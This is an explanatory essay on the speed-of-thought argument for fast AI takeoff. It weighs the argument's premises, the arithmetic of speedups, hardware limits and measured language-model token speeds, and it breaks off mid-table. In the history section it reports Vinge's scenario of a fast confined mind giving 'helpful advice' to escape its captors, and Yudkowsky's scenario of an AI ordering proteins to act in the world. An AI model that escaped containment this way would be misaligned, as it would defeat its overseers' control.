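# The speed-of-thought argument for fast AI takeoff

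## The argument and where it came from

According to the speed-of-thought argument, artificial intelligence (AI) could far surpass human abilities almost as soon as it matches them. Transistors in a computer chip switch on and off millions of times faster than the nerve cells in a brain can fire, so a machine that thought as well as a person and ran on such parts might do in minutes the thinking that took humanity centuries. Its owners could also run many copies of it at once. Versions of the argument have circulated since the 1960s, and proponents' estimates of how fast such a machine could think differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

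Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level *takeoff*. Its length matters in practice because governments and laboratories could test and correct a system that improved over years, but could do little about one that improved over a weekend. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which takes "perhaps less than 100 hours", and likened the onset of a hard takeoff to a natural disaster. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Vinge's 100 hours, a little over four days, would count as fast on Bostrom's scale.

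### The premises and the objections to them

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recommends writing out speculative arguments of this kind as premises and a conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can then see which premise they have to deny, and what denying it costs them. Set out in that way, the speed-of-thought argument runs as follows:

1. Electronic components are far faster than neurons.
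2. A human-level mind running on electronics could therefore think far faster than a human.
3. Its owners could also copy it, and run as many copies as their hardware allows.
4. Progress in science and technology comes from thinking.
5. Centuries of progress could therefore fit into minutes, and AI could go from human level to far beyond it almost at once.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about components, but a ratio between the speeds of components does not automatically carry over to minds, because a transistor flip is a much smaller piece of work than a neuron firing. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* states this objection in its title. The argument needs a figure for *serial speed*, which is how quickly one mind gets through a chain of thoughts in which each step depends on the one before. A machine's *speedup* is how many times faster than a human it completes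 the same chain.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, expected computers to reach a pulse-rate advantage of "say a million over the brain". He still thought it fairly probable that a machine of superhuman intelligence would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. On this view, fast components would not make up for having too few of them.

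The copying premise is easier to accept, because software is easy to duplicate and each copy keeps all the skills of the original. The dispute is about how much the copies would add. *Parallel copies*, or many instances of an AI system working at the same time, increase the total amount of thinking, but they do not shorten a chain of thought that a single copy has to follow from start to finish. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. Critics of this premise therefore ask how much of research can be divided into separate pieces, and how much effort the copies would need to keep one another informed. Good (1962) was relaxed about the second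 problem. He supposed that the machines would work out their own way of communicating, presumably a hierarchical one, and observed that if the communication were tight enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

The argument depends most on the claim that progress comes from thinking, which is usually the claim defended least. In a short answer to a question that the website Edge put to its contributors, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization, reasoning that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect. This shows that progress requires thinking, but not that a shortage of thinking is what limits it.

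Vinge (1993) gave a better reason in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, so each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that a machine running the same simulations much faster would bring a change as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals. The analogy has some force, because moving trial and error from the world into the mind did save an enormous amount of time. The analogy is limited, though, since a mental simulation can replace a trial only where the mind already has a good enough model of what it is simulating, and people acquire such models largely by trying things out.

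The first of two objections to this premise is that more thinking may not bring proportionally more progress. Vinge's 2005 talk included a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Each tenfold gain in speed would then add the same fixed amount, and a millionfold gain would add only six times that amount. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a similar position, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle" and does not share. In that scenario, engineers build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of these machines accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

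The other objection concerns *bottlenecks*, steps that limit the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a chemical reaction, a clinical trial or the construction of a chip factory, so a mind that thinks a million times faster would just experience a longer wait. The objection is to the assumption that thinking is the slow part of the work. It is compatible with the claimed speedup and with any view of how fruitful the thinking is.

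A further gap opens at the end of the argument, between thinking *faster* than a human and being *far beyond* human level. Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and Grace's guide summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts.
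- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

The speed and copying premises yield at most the first and second of these. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a mind that is only faster is no more intelligent. Vinge had made the same distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind at a high clock speed "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He expected the world to depend far more on "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe, although most speculation at the time relied on the weak kind.

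Bostrom addresses this gap by distinguishing what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A speed superintelligence might lack some ability but use its abundant time to invent a system that has it, so each of the three forms could eventually lead to the others. This introduces the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea is often paired with the speed argument, but Chalmers points out that the two are logically independent, since machines could become ever faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. A reader could therefore accept every premise about speed and still doubt that fast minds would design better ones, or that they could build them quickly once they had a design.

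### The arithmetic

*Subjective time* is time counted in human-equivalent thinking. A mind with a speedup of 100 has 100 subjective years in a calendar year. To find how long a given stretch of thought takes on the calendar, one divides it by the speedup:

calendar time = subjective time ÷ speedup

| Speedup | Calendar time for a subjective year | Calendar time for a subjective century | Subjective time in one calendar day |
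|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 50 days |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 3.7 days | 27 years |
| 1 million | 31.6 seconds | 53 minutes | 2,700 years |
| 10 million | 3.2 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 27,000 years |

"Centuries in minutes" requires a speedup of about ten million, at which three centuries take 16 minutes. At a speedup of one million, they take more than two and a half hours. Ten million is also the raw ratio between transistor and neuron speeds, since a transistor can switch a billion times or more per second and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. The most dramatic version of the argument therefore assumes that one transistor flip does the work of one neural spike. If it takes a thousand flips in a row to do that work, the speedup falls to 10,000 and the three centuries take 11 days.

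Eleven days would still count as a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, so the argument still works with a speedup a thousand times smaller, provided that the other premises hold. At a speedup of 50, three centuries of thought take six years, and the same reasoning gives a takeoff of moderate length. Whether the speedup is in the thousands or in the tens therefore matters more for the length of takeoff than whether it is 10,000 or ten million.

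Running more copies increases the total amount of thinking but does not make any one copy think faster. A thousand copies at a speedup of 10,000 do as much thinking in total as one mind at a speedup of ten million, so together they complete a century of one person's thinking in 5.3 minutes. In that time, however, each copy has only about 36 days of subjective time. A problem that needs a year of connected thought from one mind would still take at least 53 minutes.

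The slogan about centuries also depends on the copies, for a reason its users seldom spell out. A single mind that thinks for a subjective century does only one person's century of thinking, while the progress of the last hundred years came from a great many people. If 10,000 researchers worked in a field for a century, they put in a million person-years. Even with a speedup of ten million, a single mind would need about 37 days to match that. Fitting a whole field's thinking into minutes requires both the high speedup and thousands of copies, and the copies must cooperate about as well as the people did.

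### How the argument developed

The idea of an explosion is older than the emphasis on speed. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly then occur. His better-known 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. This argument depends on how well the machine designs, not on the millionfold pulse rate. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added that faster machines would shorten the time needed to develop still faster ones.

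Vinge's 1993 essay illustrated the difference in speed by asking readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to data, by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that over a period of years, as experienced by the prisoner, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Five such years would be about two and a half minutes for the captors. Vinge used this to argue against the proposal to keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. It works better for that purpose than as an account of scientific progress, because the prisoner only needs to outwit people and has no experiments to run. He also thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at a millionfold speedup is more than 57,000 subjective years.

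Yudkowsky (1996) combined speed with self-improvement in the essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. In its central passage, which Chalmers quotes, computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. Once AIs with human-equivalent minds do that work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, because each doubling also doubles the speed at which the AIs think. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that the laws of physics would stop it short of infinity. He also reports that the essay is labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends or its estimate of 2021 for the singularity.

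The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who worked on such technologies himself, illustrated the argument with a story in *What about the Singularity?* (2006). He took electronics to be six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. In the story, his laboratory completes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, and everyone leaves to celebrate with the computers still running. When they return 72 hours later, the AI, running a million times faster than a human, has had more than 8,200 subjective years to decide what to do next. Kuipers thought it would more than likely have gone insane from boredom, and said this was why he did not worry much. If it had instead found ways to educate itself and created a community of similar minds for company, he could see no limit to what it might accomplish. However, the AI in this story has only "electronic-speed phenomena" to work with. In 8,000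 years it could produce a great deal of mathematics and software, but it is much less clear that it would produce a new drug or material.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued from the firing rate, signal speed and energy use of neurons that a brain a million times faster than the human one is physically possible. Such a mind would complete a subjective year every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. The chapter also includes a scenario in which the AI has to act on the physical world, so it designs proteins and orders them from commercial laboratories. Waiting for the delivery makes this step last about a week, or 19,500 years of subjective time by Yudkowsky's count. He suggested that a mind with so long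 to think might well find a quicker route, and that once it had fast physical tools of its own, events would proceed at the AI's pace.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership. Its simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Both figures agree with the table above. Four hours at 10,000 times human speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, a normal length for a doctorate. Bostrom also says that a mind at this speed would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, which is too long. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or an hour and a quarter for the watching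 mind. The thesis example works only for some subjects. A doctorate in philosophy might fit into the afternoon, but one in cell biology would need experiments that can't go faster than the cells grow.

By 2022, some people warning about the dangers of AI were presenting newcomers with the full ten-million-fold speed advantage of machines over human thought. At that speed, a machine would experience ten million subjective years in one calendar year, and people would look as still to it as plants or rocks.

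Not all recent statements have moved in that direction. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) start from the same ratio but reduce it by supposing that one neural spike takes as much work as a thousand transistor operations in series. They conclude that a machine running on 2025 hardware could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. They present this as a point about what physics allows for the abstract work of human-style thinking, not as an estimate of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. They see no scientific consensus on that number, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of operations were well over a thousand.

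## How much faster than a brain a machine could run

### Firing rate, signal speed and heat

The raw ratio of ten million compares the clock of an ordinary processor, at about two billion ticks a second, with a neuron firing about 200 times a second. Comparing other components gives different ratios. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". The chapter *Scales* compares the 20 milliseconds or more that a neuron takes to react with the one and a half trillionths of a second that the fastest known electronic circuits take to switch, which makes the circuits about ten billion times faster.

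These ratios don't include the number of electronic steps needed to do the work of one neural firing. Before it fires, a neuron adds up inputs from roughly a thousand other cells. A processor that added the inputs one at a time would need about a thousand steps. A circuit with enough adders could sum them in pairs, then keep summing the results in pairs, and finish in about ten steps. The speedup therefore depends on the circuit's design as well as its clock speed.

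Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light. Hanson calculates that the boards are between one million and 300 million times faster, and takes this ratio as the maximum speedup for a brain-sized emulation if signal delays are the limit. A larger machine loses part of this advantage because its signals travel farther. At 100 metres per second, a nerve signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels two million times faster. If a machine's thoughts needed as many crossings as a brain's do, its parts would have to be within about 30 centimetres of each other for a millionfold speedup, 30 metres for a speedup of 10,000, and six kilometres for a speedup of 50.

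The comparison of heat is about energy and bears only indirectly on speed. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the machine is made of. Yudkowsky has estimated that one operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, releases around a million times this minimum. A device that worked close to the minimum could then do a million times as many operations per second as a brain on the same power. This answers the objection that a brain that fast would have to burn up, but it doesn't show how to build one. Present chips are less efficient than neurons. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 20 watts, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs 700 watts for about as many. At that efficiency, doing the brain's arithmetic a million times faster would take a million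 H100s and 700 megawatts.

### Why a clock tick is not a step of thought

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, wrote *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* in January 2024 because he kept meeting people who used the clock ratio to judge how fast AIs think. He objects that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. In each layer of a language model, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights, which are large tables of stored numbers. These matrix multiplications are the smallest steps that advance the model's work, and each takes thousands of ticks.

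Much of that time is spent fetching numbers from memory. On Nvidia's A100, the chip Erdil used as his example, reading from the nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt considers a small model of 16 weight tables on a single A100. The arithmetic for one input takes 1.6 microseconds, but reading the weights takes 330, so the chip is idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many inputs together. A batch of 256 takes about 400 microseconds, so the chip does far more work in roughly the same time, but no single input finishes sooner.

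Adding up such delays, Erdil found that an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for any matrix multiplication. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model had around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the previous result. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds and produce one token, a unit of text of about three quarters of a word. The resulting 50 tokens a second is not far from human reading speed. Twenty milliseconds is also Hanson's minimum reaction time for a single neuron, so on this calculation the factor of ten million disappears.

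Erdil concluded that the language models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though operators could run a great many at once. He argued that the standard people were applying to these models would make a pocket calculator a faster thinker than any of them. He preferred to compare total arithmetic per second. He also argued that speed trades off against quality, since a model with fewer layers answers sooner but usually less well.

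His figure of 20 milliseconds assumes economical use of the hardware, which can run faster. At his minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds. Steinhardt reached a similar result by splitting each multiplication into blocks across 512 to 2,048 A100s, one block per chip. For a model with 160 multiplications in a row, a pass took about 0.7 milliseconds. Smaller blocks would finish sooner but leave the chips idle more of the time. If the operator accepts chips that do useful work half as much of the time, each multiplication takes a quarter as long. The gains stop when memory and network delays, which are one or two microseconds per multiplication, take up most of the time. Steinhardt's estimate assumes that no other part of the network becomes the bottleneck.

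One reader of Erdil's essay replied that the objection also applies to the brain, since a single neural firing is not a useful step of thought either. This is correct, so counting ticks per token is not enough to compare the two. A fair comparison needs the number of steps in a chain of thought on both sides, and nobody has that number for the brain. Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, agreed that dividing the clock rate by the firing rate is the wrong calculation. He still expected future AIs to think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people, once engineers have had time to optimise them.

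### Building a circuit for every connection

An engineer who works on AI chips gave the most ambitious reply to Erdil's essay. Existing chips are slow because a limited number of multipliers take turns processing billions of weights. The brain has separate physical wiring for each connection, and a machine could too. He counted about 564,000 multipliers in an H100. A model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would need one multiplier per weight, and so some 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Each layer could then finish its work in a few clock cycles. He assumed the brain runs at one or two thousand steps a second and put the speedup at one to two million. He conceded that nobody would want to build the machine, because the same silicon would earn far more if it were divided among slower systems.

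In a further reply in the same discussion, a commenter considered how short the chain of operations in a matrix multiplication could be. Each number in the product of two N-by-N matrices is a sum of N smaller products. With enough circuits, a machine can compute all the smaller products at once and then add them in pairs, which takes about log₂ N rounds. A matrix 16,384 numbers wide, a typical size for a large model, would need one round of multiplication and 14 of addition. Erdil's chain of 200 multiplications would contain 3,000 rounds. If each round took ten ticks of the A100's clock, the whole chain would take about 21 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of his 20 milliseconds. The commenter thought physics probably allows a millionfold speedup of human-level thought, but regarded it as a long-term project.

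Counting rounds leaves out the time signals take to travel between circuits, and Erdil's answer depended on that delay. He considered a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, which is closer to the scale of a brain. It would need almost two billion times the area of an H100, or about two square kilometres of silicon. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock could synchronise such a chip at no more than about 300,000 ticks a second. That is 300 times as fast as a brain running at 1,000 steps a second. Erdil thought even this was extremely optimistic, because it allows time for only one crossing of the chip per tick.

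The engineer replied that nobody would make it as one chip with one clock. He would use about 10,000 chips, grouped by layer, with optical links between the groups. Erdil doubted that this would reduce the delay for a single token. He was right that separate clocks mainly let each group start on new input while later groups finish the old. That doesn't speed up a chain of thought, because each step has to wait for the result of the last. But the layout does shorten the distances. If 100 layers shared the two square kilometres equally, each would be about 140 metres across, and light would cross one in half a microsecond. The limit on the speedup would then rise from 300 to about 2,000. Stacking the chips would raise it further, as long as the heat could escape.

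Engineers have since built dedicated circuits on a small scale. In *The path to ubiquitous AI* (2026), Ljubisa Bajic announced a chip from his company, Taalas, with the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired into the silicon. It produces 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The model has 32 layers, so at two multiplications per layer, each multiplication takes less than a microsecond, well below the A100's minimum. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored its weights with only three or six bits each, which made its answers somewhat worse. SiliconANGLE reported that the chip can run only that model, and the company needs about two months to produce a chip for a new one. Its second design is for models of around 20 billion weights. AMD (2026), one of the largest processor makers, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. Dedicated circuits are evidently practical,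 but a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, more than ten thousand times the number of weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

Electronic neurons provide more direct evidence. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes BrainScaleS-1, a silicon disc 20 centimetres wide whose circuits physically behave like simplified neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. They typically run 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a second of nerve activity takes a tenth of a millisecond. One disc holds about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, and matching the synapses of a human brain would take more than two million discs. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) reports first results from a successor that runs 1,000 times faster than biology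 and has built-in processors to control how the connections change. These machines show that networks of neuron-like parts can run thousands of times faster than nerves, but not whether neurons this simple would be enough for a mind.

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lists other ways to cut the delay, including faster clocks with stronger cooling, merging several layers into one, and training a model to reach its answer with fewer intermediate words. His example is a programming task that took an already fast specialised system 1.5 seconds in 2025. He would not be surprised if all the improvements combined cut that to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster. This is a guess rather than a design, and several of the improvements involve making the model smaller.

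### What if a spike takes more than 1,000 operations?

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 transistor operations per neural spike. In their account, hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and they have to change 1,000 times in a row because the pulse meets 999 influences along its path, each of which alters the effect of the next. Only the number of successive changes affects the speed, since extra transistors working in parallel add cost but no delay. The allowance covers the information that a spike carries, but not the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires.

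The amount of electronic work needed to replace one firing of a neuron is assumed rather than measured, and doubling it halves the speedup. The table shows the speedup over a neuron that fires every five milliseconds for different amounts of work per firing.

| Work that replaces one neural firing | Time it takes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of a 2 GHz clock | 0.5 nanoseconds | 10 million |
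| 1,000 ticks in a row | 0.5 microseconds | 10,000 |
| The quickest matrix multiplication on an A100 | 4.5 microseconds | 1,100 |
| A multiplication that keeps an A100 busy | 100 microseconds | 50 |
| A full pass through a 100-layer model | 20 milliseconds | 0.25 |

The bottom row probably underestimates the speedup. A pass through 100 layers is more like a hundred consecutive neural steps than one, and the chip engineer's estimate treated each layer as one step. If a single matrix multiplication performs one step for the whole network, ordinary AI chips allow a speedup of between 50 and 1,100. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 10,000 requires circuits about nine times as fast as the A100 at its fastest. Their estimate would have to be 200 times too high for the real speedup to be 50. An error that large is quite possible, because nobody knows which features of a neuron's behaviour matter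 for thinking.

### What speed would cost

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. This is because a brain does its work in many places at once. A slow emulation can use one processor to simulate many neurons in turn, and a faster one can spread the same neurons over more processors. This works up to the "top cheap" speed, beyond which each further gain costs more than the one before. His upper figure assumes that a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits, and he adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

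Because an em's cost is proportional to its speed, one em at a million times human speed costs as much as a million ems at human speed. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses this to argue against the claim that a million top researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. Such a team would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so it would be unaffordable even if ems were cheap.

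In the economy Hanson describes, the typical em therefore runs at only about 1,000 times human speed. Managers and programmers run faster than most, and some ems run more slowly than people. He expects an em's owner to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware. His figures assume reversible hardware, which saves energy by undoing its operations instead of erasing the results. Such hardware would use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed. Commercial AI chips do not work this way.

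### From 10,000 to a million

A 10,000-fold speedup fits within the limits on distance and heat much more easily than a millionfold one. At 10,000, the machine could be 30 metres across. With the H100's efficiency and the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, it would draw seven megawatts, which a medium-sized data centre can supply and cool. At a million, the machine would draw 700 megawatts in a cube 30 centimetres wide, or about 26 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. That is about 26 times the heat density inside a desktop processor, by a rough figure from the discussion of Erdil's essay, and it leaves no room for coolant. The thermodynamic minimum is far below the energy present chips use, so physics does not rule out such a machine, but it would need hardware that wastes far less energy. Faster clocks would make the heat worse.

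At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, the obstacles lie in the design. Each step would have to finish in half a microsecond across a network the size of a brain, and the hard-wired chips that come near this speed hold a tiny fraction of a brain's connections. These chips are also mostly fixed, whereas a brain changes its connections as it learns. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that a brain with hard-wired rules could not learn. Above all, the builders would need to know which of a neuron's operations they could leave out, and nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed.

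## How fast today's AI systems think

Today's AI systems are language models, not brain emulations, and their speed can be measured directly. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model's layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The next pass can't start until then, because the new token is part of its input.

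Current models do much of their reasoning in tokens, working through a problem in writing before they answer. Tokens per second is therefore the best available proxy for their serial speed.

### What sets the time per token

Besides reading the weights and doing the arithmetic, chips that share a model have to exchange partial results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, replaced the rough figures of his earlier essay with a formula. In its simplest version for several chips, it reads:

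time per token = 4 × L × t + the larger of W ÷ (N × B) and A × b ÷ (N × C)

The first term is the time the chips spend communicating. L is the number of layers, and each layer has four matrix multiplications that must run in order. After each one, the chips combine their results, which takes time t. The second term is the time spent reading weights or doing arithmetic, whichever is longer, because a chip can do both at once. W is the size of the weights in bytes, N is the number of chips, and B is the number of bytes a chip reads per second. A is the number of operations needed for one token (about two per weight), b is the number of users served at once, and C is the number of operations a chip performs per second.

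Adding more chips of the same kind eventually makes a model slower. It shortens the time spent on reading weights and on arithmetic, but it lengthens the time spent on communication, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. For example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. A single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read them once, even if they fitted into its memory. With 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication takes 2.6, so the model writes about 234 tokens a second. With 104 chips, reading falls to 0.4 milliseconds, but communication rises to 5.9 and the speed drops to about 160 tokens a second.

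For large models, Erdil derives the shortest possible time per token:

minimum time ≈ 3 × (4 × L × h)^(2/3) × (W ÷ B)^(1/3)

Here h is the time a message takes from one chip to the next, about one microsecond. Because of the exponents, making memory eight times faster only doubles the speed, while making messages eight times faster quadruples it. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and Erdil finds that the time per token grows with about the square root of the number of weights, so a model a hundred times larger is about ten times slower. The best times per token for three sizes of Google's PaLM model fit this rule well: 4 milliseconds at 8 billion weights, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion.

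The delay between chips also explains why Steinhardt's trade of efficiency for speed stops working so early in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, without this delay operators could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

Speculative decoding avoids part of the delay. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in one pass because they are already written. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that fails. The test is designed so that the result has the same statistics as text from the large model alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per round on average. Erdil calculates that this makes Llama 3 70B two-thirds faster at the same cost and doubles the speed of the larger Llama 3.1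 405B.

A few models don't generate tokens one at a time. Google's DiffusionGemma, with 26 billion weights, generates blocks of 256 tokens at once. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that, on a single H100, it runs up to four times as fast as models that write in sequence. Diffusion models like this one start with a block of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, so they still work in steps, but fewer than sequential models do.

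Erdil's full calculation, which includes realistic overheads and speculative decoding, gives a top speed of 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. Reaching that speed takes 48 chips working for a single user, which costs about $220 per million tokens at Erdil's rental price of two dollars an hour per chip. Eight H100s can serve 58 users at once at 61 tokens a second each, for $1.31 per million tokens, so doubling the speed multiplies the cost by more than 160. Erdil also compared three generations of Nvidia hardware and found that the speed available at a given cost rose by only about 25% per generation.

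### Measured speeds

In normal use, leading models write between 50 and 80 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, reports 55 to 69 for Anthropic's September 2026 model in *Claude Fable 5.1*, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, ran at 52 in one of the firm's tests and 71 in another. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

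These speeds are close to the 50 tokens a second that Erdil calculated for a typical large model in January 2024. Models have become far more capable since then, but the leading ones, as most customers use them, hardly generate text any faster.

Specialised hardware is much faster. Cerebras, an American company, makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Each chip has 44 gigabytes of memory on the same piece of silicon as its processors, so reading from memory and exchanging results take far less time. In May 2026 Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on about 20 of its systems. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had measured it at 981 tokens a second, which was 23 times the median provider's speed and 6.7 times that of the next-fastest provider, which used conventional AI chips. Kimi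 K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, which considerably reduces the computation needed.

By August, a leading closed model was running on the same hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers, with no loss of quality. According to Cerebras, this was 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5.

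Smaller models run even faster. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee quoted by the software developer Simon Willison said that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that also runs on Cerebras chips, generated over 1,200 tokens a second. The Taalas chip is the fastest of these systems, at 17,000 tokens a second, but its model has only 8 billion weights and dates from July 2024, so it is also one of the least capable. No current system combines that speed with the abilities of a leading model.

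### What speed costs in quality and money

The simplest way to make a model faster is to make it smaller. OpenAI describes Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Willison asked both for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test. The smaller model finished much sooner but drew something like a duck fused with a bicycle, while the regular model drew a recognisable pelican. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from Anthropic, show a similar trade-off. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, Sonnet 5 was about 50% faster, at 79 tokens a second to Astra's 52, but scored 38 to Astra's 53 on the firm's general index of ability.

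Users can also ask for less reasoning, which saves time but considerably reduces ability. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 38 on a later version of the same index at its lowest reasoning setting and 50 at its second-highest. It produces tokens at nearly the same rate at both settings, 55 and 62 a second respectively, so the lower setting saves time mainly by using fewer tokens.

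Customers can pay to run the full model faster. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode for that newer model with up to the same speedup for twice the normal price. Extra speed has become much cheaper, but the maximum speedup has not grown.

Cerebras's hardware offers a larger gain, and James Wang, the company's director of product marketing, told VentureBeat that its prices are in the middle to upper range of those charged by providers with conventional chips. But its capacity is limited. Wang said the company cannot offer six other models while it serves Kimi K2.6, and it reserved the service for business customers.

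### From tokens to researcher-days

Comparing these speeds with a person's requires knowing how many tokens a day of human work takes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate about 500,000 tokens for a *researcher-day*, the work a skilled human researcher does in eight hours. The figure comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, where models wrote that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. They say it could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

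Eight hours are 28,800 seconds, so on this estimate a human researcher works at the equivalent of about 17.4 tokens a second:

speedup = tokens per second ÷ 17.4

At 50 tokens a second, a model is about 3 times as fast as a person, and at 1,000 tokens a second it is about 58 times as fast. At 250 working days a year, a century of one researcher's work is 25,000 researcher-days, or 12.5 billion tokens at 500,000 tokens a day. The last column of the table shows how much the result changes if a researcher-day takes ten times fewer or ten times more tokens.

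| Tokens per second | Time for a researcher-day | Speedup | Calendar time for a century of working days | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
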